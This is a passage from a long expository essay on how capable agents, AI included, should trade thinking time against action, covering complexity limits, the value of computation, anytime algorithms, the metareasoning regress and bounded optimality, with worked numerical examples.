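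After all those tests, the port still had 19 known faults that the old version did not. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Claude Code adopted it on 17 June. When he published his account on 8 July, Bun's general users could still get it only as a test version. The first draft took about two of the 66 days between the start of the project and his account, so a faster draft could not have brought a general release much closer.

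### When the world sets the pace

Bun's tests ran on computers, so better computers would shorten many of them, but they wouldn't make a biologist's cells grow faster. Yudkowsky places theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because almost nothing limits it except how fast mathematicians think, and high-energy physics and astronomy near the other. He says astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time.

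Most fields seem to lie between these extremes. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people limit the pace of work more than the equipment does. Faster thinkers would speed up such a laboratory considerably, until the equipment became the limit. They could then build faster equipment, but that takes longer than rewriting software.

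Yudkowsky's main answer to this problem is that thinking can partly replace experiments. He suggests picturing a fast AI as a civilization locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from the data it already has. His example is protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He argues that if an AI could solve this by thought alone, machinery built molecule by molecule would probably follow very soon.

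DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and no such molecular machinery has followed. Yudkowsky had a far more capable system in mind, and designing new molecular machines is harder than predicting the shapes of natural proteins. But AlphaFold 2 is some evidence that much laboratory work can remain after the computation is finished.

Sotala discusses a more general limit, which is that thinking cannot always make up for missing data. Forecasters can measure only a small part of the atmosphere, and small measurement errors grow as they predict further ahead. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. If an error doubled every day, for instance, a forecast that stayed equally accurate for ten more days would need starting data about a thousand times as precise. A faster processor would produce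 the forecast sooner but would not supply the missing data.

Sotala accepts the limits but rejects some critics' conclusion that intelligence beyond a certain point is of little use, because the existence of limits doesn't show that people are near them. Two forecasters with the same data can differ greatly in skill, and the better one might need fewer observations to reach the same conclusion. But someone who studied a coin for a million years still could not predict the next toss if the result depended on a movement that nobody had measured.

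### The argument from complexity

Another argument for a ceiling comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes through 20 cities and about 3 × 10^120 through 82, which is more than the number of operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed. A computer a million times faster than another could check every route through only 24 cities in the time the slower one took to check every route through 20.

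*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, sets out the argument in order to reject it. The argument's premise is that most of the problems an intelligent agent faces grow in this way. If so, even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The rewards would be only slightly larger too, with slight long-run consequences, so advanced AI would not change much.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that design their own successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human makers could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the humans, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed supply of computing power when an AI could acquire more.

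Gwern's broader reply is that the theorems concern exact solutions to every possible case, including the worst, and agents rarely need those. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Exact solutions are often feasible too, because real cases have structure that clever methods can exploit. Researchers have solved cases of up to 85,900 cities exactly. An agent can also change the problem, as when barcodes on a warehouse floor let a robot with poor vision find its way. Approximation doesn't work for breaking a code, since an almost correct key is useless, but Gwern notes that the American National Security Agency has got around strong codes by tampering with hardware and stealing keys.

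Gwern also disputes that slight advantages have only slight consequences. The best chess program's rating in 2016 and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that the program would score about 94% against him in a single game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Chess is a favourable example for his argument because the rules are fixed and chance plays no part. In less predictable settings, luck may cancel out some of the advantage, though Gwern expects luck to average out over many decisions.

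Yudkowsky disagrees with a related view that the results of thinking grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, so that going from a thousand units of work to a million would double the result. He points out that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each gain in intelligence. But he does not expect faster hardware to be a key factor in an AI's growth, and considers better algorithms more important.

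Gwern's replies convincingly rebut the claim that complexity keeps AI close to human ability. But they don't show that a real machine could compute instantly, because most of them describe ways to manage without the exact general answer that an unbounded agent would have. A real machine must find a shortcut that is good enough for the case at hand, and finding one also takes computation.

### Where "instant" is a fair approximation

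Whether a fast machine counts as instant depends on how long its thinking takes compared with the events around it. With a million-fold speed-up, a week's worth of human planning takes 0.6 seconds. A person may not have begun to answer by then, and Yudkowsky puts the reaction time of governments at weeks or months. Treating such a machine as an instant reasoner would therefore cause little error in conversation, everyday planning and most dealings with people or institutions. The same is true of laboratory work where each experiment runs for three days.

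The approximation fails when the machine competes with others that are equally fast, since a rival might act during those 0.6 seconds. It also fails for perfect chess and for exhaustive searches, where no possible hardware is fast enough. Mathematics is harder to classify. A mathematician has few experiments to wait for, so the machine would get nearly the full benefit of its speed. It could find a proof in half a minute that would take a person a year, but it would need a year to find one that would take a person a million years.

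## How long should an agent think before it acts?

A machine that can't compute instantly has to stop thinking at some point and act. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people and other organisms do this by taking the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". He was arguing against the perfectly rational agent of economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, that agent knows all its options, foresees every consequence and can work out which option is best. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes a simulated organism of Simon's that survives with very simple senses and a very simple way of choosing.

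Satisficing alone doesn't specify how good is good enough. The statistician I. J. Good offered a criterion by distinguishing type I rationality, which maximises expected utility and ignores the time and effort of deliberation, from type II rationality, which takes them into account.

Suppose that options arrive one at a time, that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and that examining each one subtracts 0.02 from the agent's final score. If the best option so far is worth *x*, examining one more will improve on it by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when *x* is 0.8, so a type II agent searches until it finds an option worth at least 0.8. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would do the same. If the deduction rises to 0.08, the type II agent lowers its threshold to 0.6 and scores 0.60 on average. A satisficer that keeps its threshold at 0.8 scores only 0.50.

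### The value of a computation

Good's definition gives the agent a goal but no procedure. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, developed one by treating each step of a search as a decision, like an action in the world. A computation takes time and changes what the agent believes, but it doesn't change anything outside the agent. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) compares thinking to buying information, except that the information comes from inside the agent. Reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop is called metareasoning.

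In the version of the theory that Schut and Wooldridge present, the value of a computation *S* is

V(*S*) = E[U(*a′*) − U(*a*)] − C(|*S*|)

Here *a* is the action the agent would take now, *a′* is the action it will take after the computation, and C(|*S*|) is the value lost because the computation takes time. E is the expected value, which is needed because the agent doesn't yet know the computation's result.

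For example, an agent has to choose between option A, which is worth 0.60, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.20 or 0.90. B is worth 0.55 on average, so without further thought the agent would take A. If it first works out B's value, half the time it will find 0.90 and switch to B, and half the time it will find 0.20 and stay with A. Its expected result rises to

½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.75

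which is an improvement of 0.15. If each second costs 0.01, the calculation is worth doing as long as it takes less than 15 seconds. A five-second calculation has a value of 0.10, and a twenty-second one has a value of −0.05.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a computation worthwhile. If B were equally likely to be worth 0.10 or 0.58, the agent would take A whatever it found out, so even a one-second calculation would be a waste.

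*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) calls the improvement of 0.15 the expected value of perfect computation. It is what the agent would gain by completing the calculation instantly, so it also measures an unbounded agent's advantage in a particular decision. In this example, that advantage can't exceed 0.15.

An unbounded agent never has a reason to refuse a computation. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler discusses the traditional principle that free information can only help a rational decision maker. On this view, apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost, and once that cost is explicit, the agent has to weigh it against the quality of the choice.

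The formula assumes that a second of delay does the same harm whatever the agent does next, which is often false. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she may have a cardiac arrest unless doctors put her on a ventilator immediately. If her condition is mild, waiting does no harm in their model, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. The harm from delay therefore depends on whether she is in respiratory failure, which is what the computer is trying to determine, so it has to average over both possibilities.

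### Answers that improve with time

An agent gains little from knowing when to stop thinking if it has no answer by then. Schut and Wooldridge mention MYCIN, an early medical program that could not make a decision until an infection had been identified for certain, even if that took 48 hours. Doctors often have to act on earlier evidence.

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it. For the travelling salesman problem, such an algorithm can start with any route and keep improving it. The algorithm's performance profile describes how good its answer is likely to be after a given running time. Engineers can estimate the profile by recording the quality of the algorithm's answers over time on many sample problems.

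Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean used performance profiles to control a robot courier judged only on time. Suppose the first minute of planning shortens the robot's trip by ten minutes, the second by four, the third by one and a half, and the fourth by half a minute. The robot should plan for three minutes and then leave, because a fourth minute of planning would save only half a minute of travel. Under Russell and Wefald's more general stopping rule, an agent keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value and acts when no computation has a positive one.

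Agents often have several decisions to prepare for. Boddy and Dean's scheduling procedure divides thinking time among them by working backwards from the last deadline. With two decisions, the agent spends all the time between the deadlines on the later one, because the earlier deadline has passed. Before the first deadline, it spends each slice of time on whichever decision will improve more. Boddy and Dean proved that this schedule is the best possible when the deadlines are known, more thinking brings diminishing returns and the decisions don't affect each other.

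*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) sets out three requirements for reasoning when the available time varies. Value dominance means that, over some range, more computing improves the overall result even after subtracting the value lost to delay. Value continuity means that losing a little time loses only a little value. A program that outputs nothing until it finishes fails this requirement, because an interruption one second before the end leaves it with nothing. The third requirement, which Horvitz calls bounded optimality, is that the system should choose whichever of its methods has the highest expected value in the situation. Russell and Subramanian use the same name for the best program a given machine can run.

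Horvitz explains the third requirement with another intensive-care patient and two ways to estimate the probability of an illness. Simulation eventually gives a precise estimate, while a simplified model gives a useful one sooner but improves it little afterwards. Horvitz draws curves without numbers, so the figures below are invented. "Quality" is what the answer would be worth if it arrived immediately. Each minute of delay takes away 10% of that value if the patient is stable and 50% if the patient is critical.

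| Minutes | Simulation: quality | Stable | Critical | Simplified model: quality | Stable | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

For the stable patient, the best choice is to run the simulation for four minutes. Running it for eight gives a more precise estimate, but the delay makes that estimate worth less. For the critical patient, the best choice is to run the simplified model for one minute. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapsed, a stored rule that needed almost no computation might be better than either. The two methods work the same way for both patients, but delay does more harm to the critical patient, and this changes which method the system should use and for how long.

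Horvitz and colleagues tried this approach on a medical model with 37 variables. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower limits for a probability and gradually brings them together. On a computer of the time, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds. One way to complete the calculation was to solve 144 smaller problems, which would take almost half an hour at 12 seconds each.

The system could often stop much earlier, because the treatment depends only on whether the probability is above a certain threshold. If the threshold is 0.30 and the probability is known to lie between 0.40 and 0.65, more computing would narrow that range but couldn't change the treatment. In preliminary results from sample cases, with assumed values for the possible outcomes, the decision could be clear well before the calculation was complete.

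### Looking only one step ahead

The value of a computation depends partly on what the agent will compute afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines this value as the expected improvement if the agent chooses the best computations from then on, minus the cost of all the computing involved. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* points out that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Russell and Wefald used the single-step assumption as a shortcut, valuing each computation as though it were the last one before the agent acts.

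An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too early. Suppose that option A is worth 0.70, and that option B's value is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 0.45. Working out either part reduces the agent's final value by 0.01. B is worth 0.45 on average, and a good result for one part raises this to 0.675, which is still less than 0.70. Neither calculation could change the agent's choice by itself, so the agent takes A immediately.

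But if both parts are good, B is worth 0.90. A better agent works out one part first, and works out the other only if the first is good. It has a one-in-four chance of finding that B is better by 0.20, which adds 0.05 on average. Working out the parts subtracts 0.015 on average, so the agent's expected result is 0.735 instead of 0.70.

Russell and Wefald concede that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same method to judge a position.

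### How much thinking a decision can justify

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) considers an agent choosing among several options of uncertain value. The agent can run simulations to learn more about the options, each at a fixed cost *c*, and at some point it stops and takes the one that looks best. The paper proves that the best policy runs, on average, no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the first example with A and B, this limit is 0.15 / 0.01, or 15 simulations.

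An individual decision can take longer than average. In one example, option 1 succeeds half the time, while option 2's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate option 2. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so one success and one failure leave the odds unchanged.

If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But each pair of simulations has a four-in-nine chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the agent with as much reason to continue as it had at the start. About once in 1,500 decisions, the agent will still be undecided after 18 simulations. It will then have lost 0.09, more than the roughly 0.083 that knowing the true rate would be worth. It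 should continue even then, because stopping would not recover the loss.

Hay and colleagues describe this as a case where the best policy could compute forever, but they prove that the probability of this is zero. An agent that looks only one step ahead would do badly here. After one simulation, a second could at most make the two options look equally good, which would not improve the agent's choice, so it would stop however little time or effort each simulation took. The researchers also prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, the best policy continues too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late.

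Sometimes there is also a fixed limit on thinking. If option 1's success rate is known and option 2's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each simulation. If *c* is 0.01, the limit is 22. This case differs because an equal number of successes and failures is informative. After 50 of each, the agent can be fairly sure that the rate is close to one half, and another result would hardly change its estimate.

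Which option an agent should investigate first can depend on the known value of another option. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Learning either value costs 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should investigate option 1 first. If it is 1, the agent should start with option 2, because it can choose the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. An agent therefore can't give each computation a fixed score based only on the option it concerns and always run the one with the highest score.

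Hay and colleagues also tested their approach on Go, using a program called Pachi. Pachi chose which moves to simulate with a rule designed for problems like choosing between slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the slot-machine rule doesn't determine when to stop. The researchers' version estimated how much another simulation could improve the current move. When the estimate fell below a set threshold, the program played the move and saved the remaining simulations for later.

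On a small 9 × 9 board, the new version won up to 64% of its games against the old one, with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move. Each simulation it ran was one that might have improved a later move, and the experimenters represented this loss by a constant that they chose by trial and error. Saving simulations helped most at intermediate allowances. When the allowance was small, stopping early led to bad moves, and when it was very large, the saved simulations added little to later moves.

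### What the agent must represent

According to *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, a system needs two models to control an anytime algorithm: one of how the answer improves with computing time, and one of how the answer's usefulness depends on when it arrives. The agent also needs a way to compare the two and stop when further thinking is no longer worth the time. If these estimates are inside the agent and affect what it does, they are represented costs.

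The strongest theoretical argument that a capable bounded agent would represent what it loses by thinking longer is that the right amount of thinking varies between situations. An agent that always thought for four minutes would do well with the stable patient and terribly with the critical one. To do well with both, it needs some internal state that differs between them and changes how long it thinks. That state could be very simple, and the theory doesn't require the agent to find thinking unpleasant. The modified Pachi had only a constant penalty on thinking time and an estimate of improvement, which was enough for it to spend less time on some moves than others.

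The argument is weaker for a machine with a narrow job. A designer can sometimes produce the best behaviour described by the theory without giving the machine any estimate of cost, as with the postal sorter. Horvitz and colleagues suggest preparing control rules in advance when calculating the value of each computation would take too long. But prepared rules work only for situations that someone anticipated. An agent that faces unfamiliar problems under changing time pressure has much more use for its own estimates. Producing those estimates also takes resources, and *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses how much of its resources an agent should spend on them.

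## If deciding how long to think also takes time, where does it stop?

To stop thinking when more thought isn't worth the time, an agent has to estimate the value of more thought, and that estimate takes time too. Checking whether the estimate is worth making would also take time, as would deciding whether to do that check. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a bet on a remote digit of pi. Expected utility theory implies that the bettor should calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

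Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, presents the regress as a series of decision problems. For example, someone is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the lowest problem, D0, the options are sums of money. D1 adds ways of working out a good sum, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed budget. D2 adds ways of choosing between those methods, D3 adds ways of making that choice, and the argument gives no reason for the series to end. In daily life people do stop, usually after a step or two. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

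Economists have the same difficulty. They often explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort each one takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, points out that this looks inconsistent. If people can't find the best action because finding it is hard, it is odd to assume they can find the best procedure.

### Lipman's fixed point

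In an example of Lipman's, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows the rules but not which choice is better, so a full list of its options must include ways of finding out, such as using a calculator. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, so the list must also include ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which adds more options to the list.

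Lipman describes this with two operations. U(*O*) is the agent's uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and D(U(*O*)) is the set of options it has once it can also try to resolve that uncertainty. Starting from the plain actions and repeating the two operations produces a longer and longer list. Lipman asks whether there is a set *O* for which

*O* = D(U(*O*))

This is a fixed point: another round would add nothing, because the list already contains every way of investigating anything on the list.

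Lipman proves that a fixed point exists. In general, an endless series of rounds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on does not reach it. But a long enough "transfinite" sequence, which continues past an endless series by treating everything it produced as a new starting point, always does. The theorist, not the agent, goes through these rounds in order to describe the agent's situation completely, and then assumes that the agent takes whatever option looks best to it. Lipman sees no alternative to that assumption, because nobody could explain why an agent would choose an option other than the one it thinks best.

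This answers Savage well by showing that a theory can include the resources that thinking uses at every level without contradiction. It doesn't help anyone build an agent, because the theory takes as given how good each option looks to the agent. Thorstad also doubts that the higher levels are very relevant to any problem a bounded agent faces, since each level takes more thought to solve than the last and the benefit soon shrinks. Other models of the regress have less encouraging results. According to Thorstad, Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* finds a solution only for an agent whose deliberation always ends in the same action, whatever the state of the world.

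### The upper levels can be harder

Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that deciding how to think is not always much quicker than thinking, so the regress can matter in practice. They study three problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form, and prove that all three are NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

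One problem is how to divide thinking time between tasks. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each. It can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on city 1 and two on city 2. If it had six hours, it should instead spend all of them on city 3, which would save 4. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, even though the company can predict the results of its thinking perfectly.

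Boddy and Dean avoid this difficulty in their scheduling procedure by assuming that more thinking always brings diminishing returns, which lets a computer work out in polynomial time how best to divide its thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves, so the assumption usually fails for part of the run.

The second problem is deciding which options to investigate. A robot can dig for gold at site A, silver at site B or copper at site C, or not dig at all.

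| Choice | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at A | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver at B | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper at C | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't dig | – | 1 for certain | – |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and testing for it would be useless. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Problems of this kind are NP-hard even if each option allows at most one test and every possible value is −1, 0 or 1.

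In the third problem, the agent has only one thing to identify but must choose the order of its tests. A robot has reached a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but the wrong choice would destroy it, so it walks away unless it is certain. If it has time for two tests, it should first drop a small object and listen. If it hears the object land, it should check whether it is indoors, and if it hears nothing, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It remains NP-hard even if each possible state of the gap allows only one answer to each test.

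These theorems are about solving every case exactly, and as Gwern points out about the travelling salesman problem, an approximation is often good enough. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are not an argument against metareasoning. But an agent can't assume that the upper levels take negligible time. One research direction Conitzer and Sandholm suggest is meta-metareasoning, which would add another level.

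### The best program instead of the best action

Russell and Subramanian end the regress by changing what the theory optimises. They compare four standards of rationality.

A perfectly rational, or unbounded, agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. No machine can do this except in a trivial environment. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it began to think. A perfect chess program meets this standard even if it runs out of time before finding the best move. AIXI doesn't meet it on any machine because it is uncomputable.

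Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, in which an agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. In chess with a time limit for each move, such an agent would run the search that finds the best move within the limit. Some quick search will usually happen to pick the perfect move, so the agent would play almost perfectly. But finding the right search may take far more work than running it, and the definition ignores that work.

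Bounded optimality avoids an endless series of decisions about how long to think by scoring the whole program, including all the time it spends deliberating. A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program performs best out of all those its machine can run. If that program spends two seconds deciding how long to think, the world keeps changing during those two seconds, and the program's score reflects any harm from the delay. A program that deliberates about its deliberation is one of the candidates, and it is the best one only if the extra thinking is worth the time.

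The formal definition starts from an agent function, a rule that gives the agent's action at each instant for every possible history of percepts. The action can be to do nothing because the agent is still thinking. Two programs that eventually play the same chess move, one after a minute and the other after an hour, therefore have different agent functions. For a machine *M*, the feasible agent functions are

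Feasible(*M*) = { *f* : some program that runs on *M* produces *f* }

A function can be computable without being feasible, because a feasible function needs a program that acts at the right moment and not just eventually. Perfect rationality picks the best agent function of all, and for chess under tournament rules no program on an ordinary computer produces it. Bounded optimality chooses among programs:

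*l*(best) = arg max(*l*) V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *l* ranges over the programs that *M* can run, and V is the average utility that a program achieves on *M* in the environments *E*, weighted by the probability of each environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of programs, 2^67,108,864. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against a given set of opponents. The standard is therefore always achievable, unlike the other three.

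Philosophers and game theorists have taken similar approaches. Rule utilitarians judge general policies instead of single acts, and Neyman's theorem on cooperation compares strategies that players with limited memory can carry out.

The best program can still make bad choices. Thorstad gives the example of someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets two other conditions. This person may turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and later take a barely acceptable one. Thorstad thinks the procedure and the act should be judged separately, though some theorists would call the booking rational because a rational procedure produced it. One poor decision doesn't show that a program falls short of bounded optimality, because a program that caught all such mistakes might be too slow.

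### Three procedures and three kinds of deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that has three decision procedures, such as three ways of reading an address. The quick one takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A program for this machine is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine acts on the best answer it has.

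With a fixed deadline, the agent knows when time will run out, and answering early brings no benefit. With a fixed time cost, every second reduces the score by the same amount, as in the taxi example, and there is no deadline. Russell and Subramanian note that this can only be an approximation, because no real loss grows without limit. With a stochastic deadline, the agent learns that time has run out only when it gets some signal, such as the arrival of the next letter. The table gives the average scores of five programs in each case. The time cost is 0.05 per second, and the stochastic deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds.

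| Program | Deadline at 7 s | Cost of 0.05 per s | Unknown deadline, 0–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or the time cost is fixed. With a known deadline of seven seconds, the slow procedure finishes just in time and is the best choice. When the deadline is unknown, the slow procedure has a 70% chance of being interrupted before it has any answer, so its expected score is only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

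The list of all three procedures has the quick answer from second 2 to second 7 and the medium answer from then on, so it scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow procedure adds nothing because it could not finish before second 14. The medium procedure alone also scores 0.25. Running the quick procedure first provides an answer worth 0.2 for five seconds but delays an answer worth 0.5 by two seconds, and these effects cancel. If the quick answer were worth 0.3, running the quick procedure first would raise the score to 0.30.

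When time may run out at any moment, it can be best to get a rough answer before working on a better one. In a simulated mail sorter with 40 possible reading procedures, running the best list of procedures in order beat using the best single procedure by about 7% when letters arrived roughly every ten seconds. The advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. The method that Russell and Subramanian describe needs only on the order of a million steps to find the best list, even though there are about a trillion possible lists, counting only those that go from the worst procedure to the best.

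Their analysis leaves out deadlines that come without any signal. They compare an agent facing such a deadline to someone walking blindfolded towards a cliff. Their example is a researcher who keeps improving a paper while someone else may publish first.

### Good enough on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality may be too demanding for anything more complicated than a mail sorter, because a program could stop being optimal if a rival saved a single instruction. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program to fall short if faster hardware would make up the difference. A program meets it if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any rival on the original machine. The same *k* must work however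 complex the environment becomes.

Under this standard, a single program can handle every kind of deadline that comes with a signal. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. In the example, it runs nothing, then the quick procedure twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick answer after half a second and the slow answer after 2.75 seconds. The original machine needs 2 seconds for the quick answer and 7 for the slow one, so it is never ahead.

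A factor of four is enough because each deadline on the list is twice the one before. If the actual deadline comes at time *t*, some deadline on the list lies between *t* and 2*t*, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. This limits the repeated work, however long the agent turns out to have.

Without a signal, this program can't determine when to stop unless somebody supplies information about how time affects the result, such as how good a result must be before the program acts on it. The guarantee is also of little use if the constant is enormous, as AIXItl's constant factor of 2^*l* can be.

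### A price on changing one's mind

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue instead that metareasoning can't solve the problem, even in principle. An agent that maximises utility minus the cost of thinking faces a new maximisation problem, which also takes resources to solve. They conclude that no agent can fully understand its own resources for deliberation.

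Instead, they picture an agent that tries to find a good option until something interrupts it. The agent never weighs utility against the cost of thinking, but its choice looks to an outside observer as though it did, and the theory describes that observed pattern.

The agent starts with a prior policy Q, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without thinking. Deliberation turns these into new probabilities P. Ortega and colleagues measure how far the agent has moved by asking how hard it would be to reach the new probabilities by random search. They assume that a smaller target is harder to hit and that the costs of narrowing a search in stages add up. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions. Narrowing a million options down to a thousand costs about 10 bits, and narrowing the thousand down to one costs about 10 more. The agent's choice probabilities are those that maximise

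Σ P(*x*) U(*x*) − (1/α) Σ P(*x*) log( P(*x*) / Q(*x*) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the distance from the prior, and 1/α is its price. The parameter α stands for the agent's resources, so a high α makes it cheap to move away from the prior. The solution is

P(*x*) = Q(*x*) e^(α U(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each option's prior probability grows by a factor that rises exponentially with its utility.

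Suppose that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and that without thinking the agent would choose each half the time.

| α | Chance of choosing the better option | Distance from the prior, in bits | Average number of options drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 1.99 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column comes from a procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option at random from its prior. It always accepts an option with the highest possible utility, and accepts a worse one with a probability that falls as α rises. If it rejects the option, it draws again. When α is 2, it accepts the worthless option about 14% of the times it draws it. The agent never calculates the formula or estimates how long it has been thinking, so the regress doesn't begin.

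The procedure also works with very large numbers of options. Ortega and colleagues ran it on a million policies and found that the number the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to α, while the gains in utility shrank. The number inspected depends on how common good policies are, not on the total number of policies.

The main weakness of the theory is that its measure of effort doesn't track time. A random search for one option in a million takes about a thousand times as many draws as a search for one in a thousand, but Ortega and colleagues' measure counts it as only twice the effort. The measure also ignores how hard each option is to assess. In Lipman's bet, an agent that goes from an even chance to certainty has moved by one bit, whether the number has three digits or 500, though the longer number takes much more arithmetic. Ortega and colleagues assume that all the limits on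 an agent can be condensed into a single parameter, α, which is convenient for describing behaviour but omits the distinction between seconds, energy and memory that an engineer would need. The theory also takes α as given, and an agent that had to choose its own α would face the regress again.

### Who finds the program, and how long should they look?

Neither answer requires the agent to work out the best way to think. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, somebody or something else has to find the agent's program, and that search takes time too. The search is easy for a mail sorter. For a broader class of programs, they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve, and they expect much of the search to happen through learning.

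They do prove that learning can produce a program close to the best one. Suppose a learning algorithm finds procedures each within 0.02 of the best available for their running time, and estimates their quality to within 0.01. The program built from them then scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the best one. They assume that the running times and the probabilities of different deadlines are known, and leave learning these to future work. The learning algorithm is also outside the agent, so the score doesn't include the time spent learning.

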